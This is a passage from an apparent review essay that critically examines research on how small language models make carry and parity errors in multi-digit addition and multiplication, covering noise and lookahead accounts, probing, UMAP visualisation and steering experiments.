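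As predicted, the measured error rate peaks near whole-number potentials and is low between them. The formula explains 80 per cent of the variance in the off-by-one error rate for Qwen3-4B and about 70 per cent for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The first and last digits of the answer follow different curves.

However, the fitted noise seems too small to explain all the errors. If potentials are spread evenly between whole numbers, σ = 0.05 would make about 4 per cent of digits wrong and leave roughly two thirds of answers completely correct. Qwen3-4B got only 28 per cent completely correct in the researchers' correction experiment, which also used three 10-digit numbers. The unusual behaviour of the first and last digits may account for some of the gap.

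### Noise or a short lookahead

Errors could also cluster near whole-number potentials even if the model doesn't represent a continuous quantity. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that a model writing from left to right looks only one column ahead to decide on a carry. With two numbers, that column determines the carry unless its digits sum to 9, in which case the model has to guess. With three numbers, the model has to guess when the digits sum to 8, 9, 18 or 19. The potential in these cases is always between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2.2, so this rule also produces error peaks around 1 and 2.

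Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B struggled with the first digit of a three-digit sum when the tens digits added up to 9, but they seem to do better than guessing. The rule should get about 95 per cent of first digits right, because 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9 and a guess is right about half the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4 per cent because they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Gemma scored 97.1 per cent without a worked example and 98.0 per cent with one, while Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5 per cent. The models may use some information from beyond the next column.

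Comparing matched sums could distinguish the two accounts. Both 140 + 230 + 332 and 144 + 234 + 324 equal 702, and both have a potential of 1.02 for the hundreds digit. If noise in the potential causes the errors, the two sums should be equally hard. Under the lookahead rule, the first should be easy because its tens digits add up to 10, while the second should fail half the time because its tens digits add up to 9. Wen and colleagues don't report this comparison. Bie and colleagues' close carries can't distinguish the accounts either, because their column sums include the incoming carry. A column sum of 10 can therefore come from digits that add up to 9 plus a carry, which the lookahead rule can't resolve.

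### Reading the right digit from a wrong answer

If an error is a small slip, the activation might still contain the correct digit. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B on 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong. In the last layers, probes recovered the correct first digit more than 90 per cent of the time, so they must have recovered it in about 80 per cent or more of the sums the model got wrong.

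A probe might do the addition itself, so Sun and colleagues also checked an early layer. Probes there could read each digit of the two inputs with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but probes couldn't read the correct answer until much later layers. This suggests that the later probes rely on work the model has done. The researchers conclude that these probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer rather than find a clean copy of it.

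Wen and colleagues report that a probe identified the correct digit from Qwen3-4B's activations with 94.9 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence about errors, because the model is usually right and a probe can score well by reading the digit the model is about to write. Replacing the model's output with the probe's reading is a better test, and it corrected only 32 per cent of the wrong digits. The correct digit is therefore sometimes recoverable from a wrong answer's activation, but in this experiment it usually was not.

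Their consistency check uses two probes, one for the last digit of the column sum and one for the carry potential. It accepts the model's digit if some carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential would produce it. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with one calculated from the two probes. The table compares this check with directly replacing the model's digit with the correct-digit probe's prediction. Each cell gives the percentage of correct digits, followed by the percentage of completely correct answers.

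| Model and length of numbers | No correction | Direct replacement | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 86.3 / 28.1 | 89.1 / 30.0 | 89.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 10 digits | 72.9 / 31.7 | 85.0 / 37.8 | 84.9 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 93.3 / 56.3 | 95.5 / 64.4 | 94.6 / 57.1 |

The check beats direct replacement in only one of the three models. Wen and colleagues treat its success as causal evidence for the paths, but that success requires only that probes can read a column sum and a carry. They also say that the check, unlike direct replacement, relies on the model's own coherence, although they trained both of the check's probes on the true values. The check doesn't work especially well on off-by-one errors either. At the fifth digit, it fixed 15 per cent of them and 25 per cent of other errors.

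A further test gives better evidence that carries are the weak point. The researchers got 96.0 per cent of digits correct when they supplied the true carry and read only the column sum from the activation, but 90.5 per cent when they supplied the true column sum and read the potential. The potential is therefore harder to read accurately, though this could partly reflect a weakness of the probe.

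### How much of the picture comes from UMAP

UMAP assumes that the points lie on a manifold, and it produces a layout whether or not they do. It can stretch gaps, close them or tear a continuous surface, so a smooth strand in the plot isn't evidence of a smooth strand in the activations. In the paper's main plot of the final layer, the paths between digits are continuous, but they fall into separate pieces in Aligned UMAP, which keeps each layer's layout close to the previous one. Wen and colleagues attribute the breaks to the method, but if the method can create breaks, there is also reason to doubt the continuous paths in the main plot.

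Repeating the plot with t-SNE showed the same clusters and strands, but t-SNE, like the original method, works by keeping neighbours together, so it is not a fully independent check. PCA showed only the digit clusters, but its first two components hold just 18 per cent of the variance, so it could easily have missed the strands.

The researchers also took measurements in the full 2,560-dimensional space, which are more informative. For each column sum, they measured the distance from every activation to the centre of a reference cluster. This distance grows as the carry potential moves away from that cluster's typical value in either direction, so the ordering by potential is not an artifact of UMAP. However, this doesn't show that the path is curved, because a straight line would produce the same pattern. They also found that the estimated intrinsic dimension of each path was consistently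 low, but this doesn't establish curvature either.

The geometry of a calculation is also hard to infer from the final layer, because the model turns that layer's activation directly into a choice of digit. Activations that produce the same digit should cluster together however the model added. The paths could bend for the same reason. Even if an earlier layer represented the potential along a straight line, the final activations would still have to pass near the output vectors for 1, 2 and 3, which need not lie on one line.

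This also affects the steering experiment. The researchers took a column sum ending in 3 and moved final-layer activations along the line between the clusters for 4 and 5. In the four cases they describe, the output digit changed after smaller moves for the two errors (0.1 and 0.3) than for the two correct answers (0.5 each). Moving towards the cluster for 5 will tend to favour 5 in any model that reads its output from this layer, and uncertain cases should change first. The result shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the model computed the carry along it.

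Earlier layers provide some evidence that the information isn't only a by-product of the output. Probes for the digits were close to chance until layer 24, where their accuracy rose sharply. Applying the model's output weights directly to the activations didn't reveal the digits until about layer 30. Between those layers, the model seems to hold the result without having converted it into output tokens yet. The probes show that the digits can be read from these layers, but not that they lie on the same paths. Aligned UMAP plots of the intermediate layers show an ellipse at layer 24 that later separates into strands.

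The arrangement of the digit clusters is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues found 0 and 9 far apart and argue that this prevents errors between the two. Sun and colleagues saw a circular layout in Gemma 2 2B, but their plot included only sums between 200 and 999. The first digit was never 0, so the plot can't show whether 0 lies next to 9.

Qwen3-4B might also separate 0 from 9 for a simpler reason. If a column sums to 9, an incoming carry changes its digit to 0 and sends another carry to the left. The model has already written the digit on the left, correctly in this data, so it can use that digit to tell the two cases apart. Errors between 0 and 9 could then be rare whatever the shape of the representation.

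The peaks in the error rate don't require a curved manifold, because the formula contains only one number, the potential, and its noise. A model that held the potential along a single straight direction and rounded it down would make the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of shapes doesn't help here, because without preprocessing it is inconclusive about the units carry in addition. The error data therefore supports a noisy estimate of the carry, and perhaps a short lookahead, much more than any particular geometry.

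### Errors that keep parity

Multiplication produces a different pattern of mistakes. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit numbers, the noisy-carry formula fitted worse than a flat line (R² of −1.74). The potential is harder to define in multiplication, where a column can contain several partial products and the carry can reach 17.

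In the tens column, Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits, and 92.7 per cent of them had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44 per cent expected if wrong digits were random. If the correct digit was 4, for example, the model was much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 per cent of errors were off by one.

Small slips on a circle of period 10 can't explain the errors in the tens column, because neighbouring digits on that circle have opposite parity. A representation with separate parts for periods 2 and 5 could explain them if the period-2 part were more reliable. Bolton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they didn't examine activations, and a model could also track parity with a few narrow rules and no circle.

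The effect also varies between models. The share of tens-digit errors that kept parity was 69.5 per cent in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but close to chance in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The last two were also much less accurate, with 25 and 29 per cent of products correct, so too many of their errors may have been random for a pattern to appear.
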